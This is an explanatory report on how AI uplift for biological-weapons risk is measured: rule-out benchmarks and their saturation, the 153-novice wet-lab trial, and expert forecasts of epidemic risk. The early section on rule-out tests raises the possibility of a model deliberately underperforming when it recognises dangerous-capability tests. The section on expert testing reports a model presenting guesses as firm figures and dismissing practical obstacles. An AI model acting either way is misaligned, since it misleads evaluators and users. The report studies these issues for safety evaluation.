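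In November 2026, Reflection published a planning trial of its model Beam. Novices drafted a plan with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people could already download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the small trial produced no statistically significant result. It covered a single pathogen, and one expert scored the plans against a rubric. The trial compared Beam with another recent model, so it can show only whether Beam adds to the help novices could already get, not how much AI helps them overall.

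*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares biology with other CBRN fields, using thresholds that the researchers set beforehand. Uplift was lowest in biology and most worrying for radiological weapons. In chemistry, the researchers detected no improvement in the scientific quality of people's work. But one measure of help with the operational side came close to the threshold, and a rubric that graded only the science would have missed it.

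### What a test can rule out, and why that stopped working

For several years, companies used benchmarks mainly to show that a model was safe. They reasoned that if a model can't supply knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, it can't help much with the parts of the work that depend on that knowledge. Evaluators call this kind of test a "rule-out" evaluation. A high score doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, because building a weapon also requires many things that the test doesn't cover.

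A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model may refuse questions that it could answer. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on one of their task sets, and two of the four models they tested refused most or all of the questions in that set. Companies try to avoid this problem by testing versions without safeguards, but Anthropic noticed that such a version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. A model might also do badly on purpose if it has learned to recognise tests of dangerous abilities.

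Once models overtook the experts, test scores could no longer show that a model was safe. Suppose a fifth of new models are dangerous and every dangerous model beats the experts on a certain test. If only 10% of harmless models also beat the experts, a score above the experts' raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%. If 90% of harmless models do, the probability rises only to 22%. In either case, a model that didn't beat the experts would be harmless, but hardly any models score that low.

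Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score too high for it to yield useful information, which can happen long before they reach 100%. Recent models still get around four in ten questions wrong on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it could in principle measure further progress. It is saturated only as a way to rule out notable ability, because all these models score far above the expert average that Anthropic uses as its threshold. Two longer virology tasks can no longer rule out notable ability either. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, above the threshold of 0.80.

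In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out. When it described Mythos Preview two months later, it left out the weapons-related tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. The company said that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", and that the remaining methods involved more fundamental uncertainty. It now calls its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk.

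Anthropic still tries to rule out a more advanced capability, the ability to replace the handful of world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. It relies largely on expert opinion to do this. Experts work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and gave it a median rating of 2, with no 4s. For Mythos 5.1, the median among biologists was again 2. Two chemists gave it a 3, and another gave it a 0.

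Ratings like these cover things that a multiple-choice test can't, such as a model's judgement and whether it can identify a hopeless plan. They are also much harder for an outsider to check. A regulator can repeat a benchmark and get roughly the same score, but a second panel of experts might reach a different verdict. With three chemists rating on a scale from 0 to 3, the result depends heavily on whom the company asked.

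Developers are also writing harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new ones that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that academics have carried out but not yet published, so it cannot have seen the answers during training. In another, it invents new methods of analysing biological data. These tests may remain informative for longer, but they measure general scientific ability, so a good score is less direct evidence of a dangerous ability than a good score on a virology test.

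### What written work leaves out

Some tests are poor measures even of the skills they are meant to test. Anthropic plans to drop a test on screening DNA orders because its automatic marking can reject valid answers and accept designs that would not work biologically. Tests may also be less ambiguous than real science. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that existing benchmarks, which use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

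A written plan may also look better than it is. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it made errors of scale, offered guesses as firm figures and, until challenged, assured users that practical obstacles would not be a problem. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% confident of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without AI. Anyone who acted on such answers in a laboratory would often be working from a mistake without knowing it.

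However, there is evidence that AI can make up for missing expertise, at least on paper. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group ran a defensive exercise in which five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the teams included an expert on plant diseases. The graders could not reliably tell which teams these were, and the best team without an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge. But every team had AI, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion believed the task would have been impossible without AI, which suggests that it helped but doesn't measure how much.

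Even a perfect plan does not show that a person could carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", an improvement in what a person can physically do. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing and hard to write down. Anthropic likewise warns that even experts would face a large gap between having a protocol that earns full marks and carrying it out. Planning exercises also do not test whether a person could obtain what the plan requires, keep the project secret for months or persist after repeated failures.

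Written scores would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how closely the scores track laboratory results. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million to a University of Virginia team to find out. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, the team plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields and assign them at random to a leading AI model or to web search. The students will write or correct laboratory protocols. Scientists at the company Signature Science, who will not know which group wrote each protocol, will grade it and then try to carry it out using harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

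Each protocol will therefore have a written grade and a laboratory result. If protocols with high grades usually work, planning exercises will become much stronger evidence. If many of them fail, regulators will have reason to discount the gains that companies have reported from written exercises. Because professionals will do the laboratory work, the study can show whether AI helps students write protocols that work, but not whether the students could carry them out themselves. In the trial of 153 novices who did their own laboratory work, part of the problem was the models' written advice, which *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found was frequently wrong.

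## Does AI help untrained people in a real laboratory?

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial of 153 novices between June and August 2025. It is the largest published test of whether AI helps untrained people with hands-on biology. AI made no detectable difference on the main measure: 4 of the 77 participants with AI finished all the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Some people took this as confirmation that a lack of practical skill keeps novices from doing dangerous biology. Others thought it showed only that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. The two interpretations imply very different things about the risk from today's models, and later work on the trial's records gives some support to each.

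### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates and half were in biological fields, so they were not representative of the public. Everyone took a safety course and a four-hour course on using AI models before a statistician randomly assigned them to groups. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over the next eight weeks.

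The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The other group could use search engines, videos and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post in them. The researchers blocked AI tools on that group's devices, including the AI summaries in search results.

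Participants attempted five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks involving cells, DNA and a harmless virus, and a measurement task. The core tasks stood in for making a virus from scratch. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

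Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording its main outcome before it began, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards. They did lower the success threshold for the virus task after the last session, because the supplies they had provided made the original unrealistic, but they did so before they knew who had been in which group.

### A result that rests on nine people

The completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it (P = 0.759). If AI had no effect, the AI group would do at least this well in about three out of four such trials, so the result gives no sign that AI helped people finish. However, only nine people finished, so luck had a large influence on the comparison. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have put that group ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

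The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI would cut a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters at the lower end, and raise it from 6.6% to about 17% at the upper end, or about 10 more successes per 100 people who try. A government would want to know which is closer to the truth, but it can't learn that from the main result.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Based on the success rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the researchers had assumed. The absence of an effect that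 large surprised most of the 77 forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

### What the pooled estimate excludes

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

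This makes a very large effect unlikely. If the statistical model is right, there is about a 2.5% chance that AI multiplies success on a typical task by more than 2.62. But the interval also includes a doubling, no effect and a slight reduction in success. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered result, though other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

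A ratio of 1.42 would raise a success rate of 10% to about 14%, or one of 50% to 71%. Small gains could also multiply over a long project, but the trial doesn't show this. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make success at all three 2.9 times as likely. In the trial, the ratio estimated with the same model for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

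All these figures are averages for novices who had eight weeks and access to mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### Faster progress on single steps

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
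| DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest difference was on the cell task, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This second result is less certain than its P value implies, because leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented, and because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

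Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last step of the DNA task. These results depend on each other, because somebody who gets stuck on one step can't complete the next, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. A model that accounts for this order gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

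AI therefore seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish. Partial progress raises the risk of an attack only if people who get further eventually succeed, and the trial ended too soon to show whether they would.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

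### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with results more favourable to AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Los Alamos says that OpenAI provided the models. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

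If AI made no difference, groups this small would still show a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Everyone who failed could try again. The paper reports final totals of four successes with AI and three without, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to only two without. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's success rate measures what novices could do without expert help.

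The pilot was more useful for finding out how AI advice fails. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. The researchers concluded that future studies should focus on recording where people get stuck and how AI helps, because participants vary too much and trials will usually be too small for tests of statistical significance. Those records could help companies design safeguards, but they can't replace an estimate of how much AI helps.

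They also recommend choosing a task that hardly anybody can finish without AI, so that AI has room to make a difference. The core tasks in the larger trial met this condition, but hardly anybody finished them with AI either. This is evidence against a very large effect, but there were too few successes to measure a small one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported more positive findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had an AI model, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no sample sizes or success rates and doesn't say how novices did without AI, so outsiders can't tell how much the model helped. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

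### When the advice was wrong

The DNA task had one of the lowest success rates in the larger trial, and it was the only task on which the AI group did worse. Participants had to plan the work on a computer and then carry it out by hand. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and 56 of them seemed to have requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded. Most people seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

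Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people chose the wrong materials and another 4 chose an unsuitable method. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

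The 77 people in the AI group therefore divide into 17 who never requested materials, 31 who worked from a bad plan, 17 who had a good plan but failed in the laboratory, and 12 who succeeded. Poor planning stopped more people than poor technique did, although planning is where a chatbot ought to be most useful. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but got them right about as often.

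If the 31 people with bad plans had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those with good plans, about 13 more would have finished the task. That would have doubled the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who arrived at a good plan may have been more careful or more able than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the hands-on stage.

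Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and that they give much better answers to badly written questions. Both changes should help novices especially, because they are the least able to notice errors or ask precise questions. Measuring how much the new models help in the laboratory would require another trial.

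### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How long the 2025 result remains a guide to the risk depends on why people failed. If the main obstacle was bad advice, the result will become outdated as models improve, but if it was a lack of tacit knowledge, better advice may make little difference.

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, supports the second explanation. It argues that in biology "the real bottleneck is often skill, not knowledge", because a novice may be unable to turn a correct protocol into the right sequence of small actions. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past state and terrorist programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues more broadly that the know-how belongs to people and teams who have worked together for years, and that others can't easily acquire it from documents. The participants' preference for YouTube fits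 this view, since a video can show things that are hard to put into words.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, take the opposite side in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a long procedure reliably and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They point out that school pupils and amateurs regularly learn the basics, and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only those basics, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection.

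The trial partly supports each side. Its designers had expected the cell task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group taught themselves to do it within eight weeks, which favours Jia and colleagues. But of the 29 people in the AI group who had a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed, even though they could use a model throughout to help find out what had gone wrong. For them, hands-on work was an obstacle, at least within the time they had.

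The main disagreement is about which skills an attack would require. If basic skills are enough, a few weeks of practice would remove much of the obstacle. If a project would eventually run into problems that only an experienced scientist could solve, most novices would fail however well they handled the equipment. Experiments with harmless tasks can show how quickly people learn particular skills, but not that those skills would be enough to build a weapon. Researchers also have good reason not to publish a detailed account of which skills would be enough. A trial in which everyone works alone also doesn't test a team's shared know-how, which is central to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

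Even if Jia and colleagues are right, AI may not add a lot of risk. If novices can learn basic laboratory work in weeks from videos, the risk without AI is higher than many people assume, and AI can add less to that part of the project. It would add more where novices still fail for lack of correct information, as they did in planning the DNA task.

### Would a different trial give a different answer?

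The trial was easier than a real project in several ways. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or hide what they were doing. They practised the tasks separately, without combining them into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Active Site adds that the virus in the trial is easier to make than some viruses that cause disease. The AI group also had models without the usual filters, so the results show what the models could do, not what the public could get from the versions with safeguards.

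Other conditions made success less likely. Participants had 156 hours in total, could not study between sessions, and could not email a specialist or ask questions on a forum. They were paid volunteers, with a bonus for finishing, while a person set on causing harm might persist for years. Some of these restrictions applied equally to both groups and may not have changed the difference between them, but the time limit could have. If AI mainly helps people get started, a short trial may end before that benefit shows in the final result. It is equally possible that, with more time, the internet group would have caught up.

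Another uncertainty is whether more practice with AI would have improved the participants' results. Some hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment may reveal more than a novice's description. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task, unlike the heavier users in AISI's studies. The trial also used models from the same generation as those that helped novices so much with written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The two studies differed in their tasks and participants, but the contrast suggests that succeeding in the laboratory takes more than knowing how to get a good answer from AI.

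The argument for testing trained scientists instead of novices is that they would benefit from a new model first, so a regulator who waits until novices succeed may be warned late. The argument for testing novices is that there are many more of them. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt an attack if they thought they could succeed. We would then expect 250 potential attackers among 250 million untrained people and 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. An expert's chance of success would have to be 1,250 times a novice's for the two groups to pose the same risk.

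That ratio is less decisive than it seems, because a novice's chance may be close to zero. The calculation also leaves out everyone between the two extremes. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, according to figures in Jia and colleagues. People with a degree and some laboratory experience greatly outnumber PhD biologists, and they already have many of the skills that the trial's participants had to learn. Better advice may make the most difference to this group, but neither the Los Alamos pilot nor the larger trial tested them.

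There is some evidence that AI can help specialists in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes proposed by the company's GPT-5 made one routine procedure 79 times as efficient. Trained scientists did the laboratory work. The figure compares two versions of the procedure, not scientists with and without AI. No randomised laboratory trial of the second comparison appears to have been published.

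Such a trial would be difficult to run. Scientists vary more in experience than novices do, from recent graduates to professors with 20 years in the field, so chance differences between small groups could hide the effect of AI. One remedy is to have each scientist do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. In an account published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the novice trial adds that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that research with more potential for misuse needs closer oversight.

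### Trials are slower than model releases

The novice trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researchers gave participants access to new releases from the three companies, but one arrived only four days before the end. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis followed nine months later. By contrast, companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

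METR therefore argues for running trials about every six months, separately from model releases. Companies would still use quick written tests for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. No laboratory trial of similar size using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the largest published experiment tested models that are now more than a year old.

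According to the account, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost less than one widely used biology benchmark, which reportedly cost $2.9 million, and a rule that cost the economy $1 billion a year would cost as much each year as 500 such trials. A more conclusive trial would cost more, because researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 12%. Giving participants an extra model adds little to the cost, but finding out which model helps most would require a separate group for each.

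Releasing a model before running the trial is reasonable only if the company can correct a mistake. A company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if the trial shows more uplift than expected, though the public bears a higher risk for the few months until then. If people can download the model, the company can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards, so a trial that finishes after the release comes too late for the company to restrict that model.

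## How far can expert forecasts be trusted?

Written tests and laboratory trials don't give the probability that somebody will cause an epidemic, so a government that wants this number has to ask people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute has published two surveys on AI and biological risk, and some of the predictions have already turned out wrong. AI passed a difficult virology test years earlier than most specialists expected, but then helped novices in the laboratory much less than most forecasters expected.

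### The 2025 survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist answered 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 abilities that AI models might acquire and asked for new estimates assuming AI had acquired them. The specialists' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

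Participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular virus, the specialists' median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that nobody could download the leading models, that companies protected those models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

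Taken literally, that drop of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, because the epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people. Preventing those deaths would be worth about $11 billion a year at the $13 million per death used earlier for break-even analysis. But the scenario is very different from present conditions. People can already download capable models, and in the Active Site trial only about 5% of novices with AI finished the core tasks.

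Conditional estimates are also easy to misread. A specialist asked to suppose that AI beats virologists at a test probably assumes that it has improved at many other things too. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore doesn't measure how much that one ability adds to the risk.

### An ability that arrived early

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, which concerns long written answers about biological threats.

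Taken literally, the specialists' answers imply that the risk is now 1.5% a year. The institute's later survey gives some reason to doubt that figure. It took place no earlier than August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, and the median answer to a very similar question was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different panels, and some people in the later one may not have heard about o3's score. The specialists may also have pictured a far more capable assistant than the model that passed the test, which would fit the gap between AI's scores on written tests and its effect in the laboratory.

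### Predicting the novice trial

For the later survey, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would finish all three core tasks in the Active Site trial. These are the median answers:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
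| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity specialists' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists did worst, and much of their error came from overestimating novices working without AI. They expected those novices to succeed more than four times as often as those novices actually did. People who have done this work for years may find it hard to imagine how a beginner gets stuck.

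However, the ranking depends partly on what is being predicted. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. AI produced no detectable improvement, so the virologists were closer on relative uplift, even though they were much further off on the success rates with and without AI.

The groups are also small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. The trial result is uncertain too, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% is slightly above that range, but the overall median of 27% is far above it.

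*Forecasting Social Science* analysed 100 research projects, 66 of them with known results, and found that forecasters overestimated effects on average. Their average forecast still helped predict which effects would be larger. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, which is consistent with the virologists' poor forecasts.

### Why the surprise changed so little

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus fell considerably more.

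The forecasters also said how their risk estimates would change if a future trial had a different result. The median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 0.3% if AI made no large difference.

Such answers make sense if much of the risk doesn't depend on novices. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% come from accidents, states and skilled attackers, and that the remaining 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. A fivefold uplift would raise the novices' part to 0.5 points and the total to 0.7%. A tenfold uplift would raise the total to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. This breakdown is hypothetical and doesn't come from the survey.

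The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range. The range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how confident each of them was. They expected 11% to succeed by 2030. These forecasts stay very close to a single result from 2025, and they may prove too low, since the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

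Pairing the trial with a survey did help in one respect, because the forecasters had recorded their predictions in advance and nobody could claim afterwards that the result was obvious. METR recommends registering predictions for future trials too.

### A 200-fold disagreement

The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covers a 200-fold range.

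If the epidemic kills 100,000 people, a rule that costs $1 billion a year must remove about 8% of the risk to break even at a forecast of 1%, and about a quarter of it at the median forecast of 0.3%. At a forecast of 0.005%, removing the risk completely would be worth only $65 million a year.

Even the best forecasters disagreed widely about the risk. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists. Their median risk estimate was 0.18%, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. After they learned the trial's result, their median fell to 0.10%.

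The full group's answers were much closer together in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial's result. Some may have moved towards the middle because of the new evidence, and others because they didn't want to be outliers. The agreement is a reason to trust the number more only to the extent that it came from the evidence.

### An epidemic that nobody intended

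Parry and colleagues count both deliberate releases and accidental laboratory escapes as human-caused outbreaks, so their 0.3% is not an estimate of the risk of an attack, with or without AI. A rule that stops chatbots from helping attackers would do little to prevent accidents in legitimate laboratories. Righetti separately estimated the risk from lone attackers, before AI crosses certain thresholds, at 0.15%.

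Including accidents also makes the forecast harder to check. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Covid-19 caused far more casualties than that, but UnHerd reported that the bet was still unsettled in 2021 because nobody had established whether the virus came from a laboratory or an animal. Rees (2021) discussed whether it was time to name a winner in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*.

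The same dispute affects estimates of future risk. If Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, people have caused at least one epidemic of this size in the past 50 years, which suggests a rate of about 2% a year. If it didn't, the historical rate may be far lower. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI could therefore give very different answers because they disagree about how Covid-19 began.

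### What a track record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Trial results and the dates when AI reaches a given score are suitable, because the outcomes are known within a few years and aren't nearly certain in advance. Catastrophes are unsuitable because they are so rare. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each of 1,000 separate events a 0.3% chance, only about three would happen.

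We will therefore learn almost nothing from the 2028 question about whose forecast was better. If the year passes without an epidemic, forecasts of 0.005% and 1% will both look right. Even waiting much longer would help only a little. Suppose one person puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The first would give a 97% chance of ten years without an epidemic and the second 86%, so a decade without one would hardly favour either estimate. A century without one would favour the lower estimate by only about three to one.

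The alternative is to find out who forecasts ordinary events well and trust those people about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the tournament's superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than its biorisk specialists did. The two groups' records on short-term questions don't show which group is right.

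Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat the simple rule of always predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Always predicting no catastrophe would likewise score well until one happened. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat a rule that extended current trends.

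No group was best at everything. The superforecasters came closest to the success rates in the novice trial, but they had been worse than the specialists at predicting AI progress. On four measures of AI ability, they had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. One was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters considered 2.3% likely and AI achieved in July 2025. Forecasting AI-assisted epidemics requires judging both how hard laboratory work is for beginners and how fast AI improves, and people who are good at the first may not be good at the second.

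Very small probabilities are also difficult to express. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that members of the public gave surprisingly different answers about unlikely events when asked for percentages rather than odds. Specialists may be less prone to this, but someone with no strong reason to prefer 0.1% to 0.01% may well choose whichever feels more natural to write.

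### An old forecast that can be checked

In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their estimates of the chance of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The median was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were much higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because a minority of experts considered an attack very likely. Answers for the ten-year period ranged from 0% to 100%.

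Nearly two decades later, none of the biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attacks in the questionnaire had occurred, according to a review by Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They conclude that the experts predicted poorly.

That verdict is fair for the highest estimates but harsh on the medians. An expert who gave a biological attack a 20% chance over ten years also gave an 80% chance that it wouldn't happen. The case against the experts becomes somewhat stronger if one takes all four kinds of attack together. If the four were independent, the ten-year medians would imply a 33% chance of seeing none of them. (Lugar warned that they were not independent, but the survey's own figure for the combined risk, as much as 70%, implies about the same.)

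Booker and colleagues also extend the test to 20 years by treating each five-year estimate as if it applied to four periods in a row. On that assumption, someone who said 10% should have put the chance of 20 years without an attack at 66%, and someone who said 55% should have put it at 4%. The two decades without an attack are therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates, but they can't show whether the true five-year risk was 10%, 1% or less. All of these experts' estimates were also far higher than the 0.3% a year in the recent surveys, a figure that would take much longer to check.

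Some experts may also have answered 50% to mean that they didn't know. Across the four kinds of attack and both periods, about 12% of the estimates were between 50% and 59%, compared with roughly 4% in each of the neighbouring bands, and Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts simply wrote 50%. The journalist Carl Bialik objected in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate danger because it makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar had chosen people whose opinions he respected, and none of those who answered the question thought their country spent too much on preventing the spread of weapons. The 2025 survey also recruited partly from biosecurity think tanks and workshops, although the superforecasters, who had less professional stake, gave similar answers.

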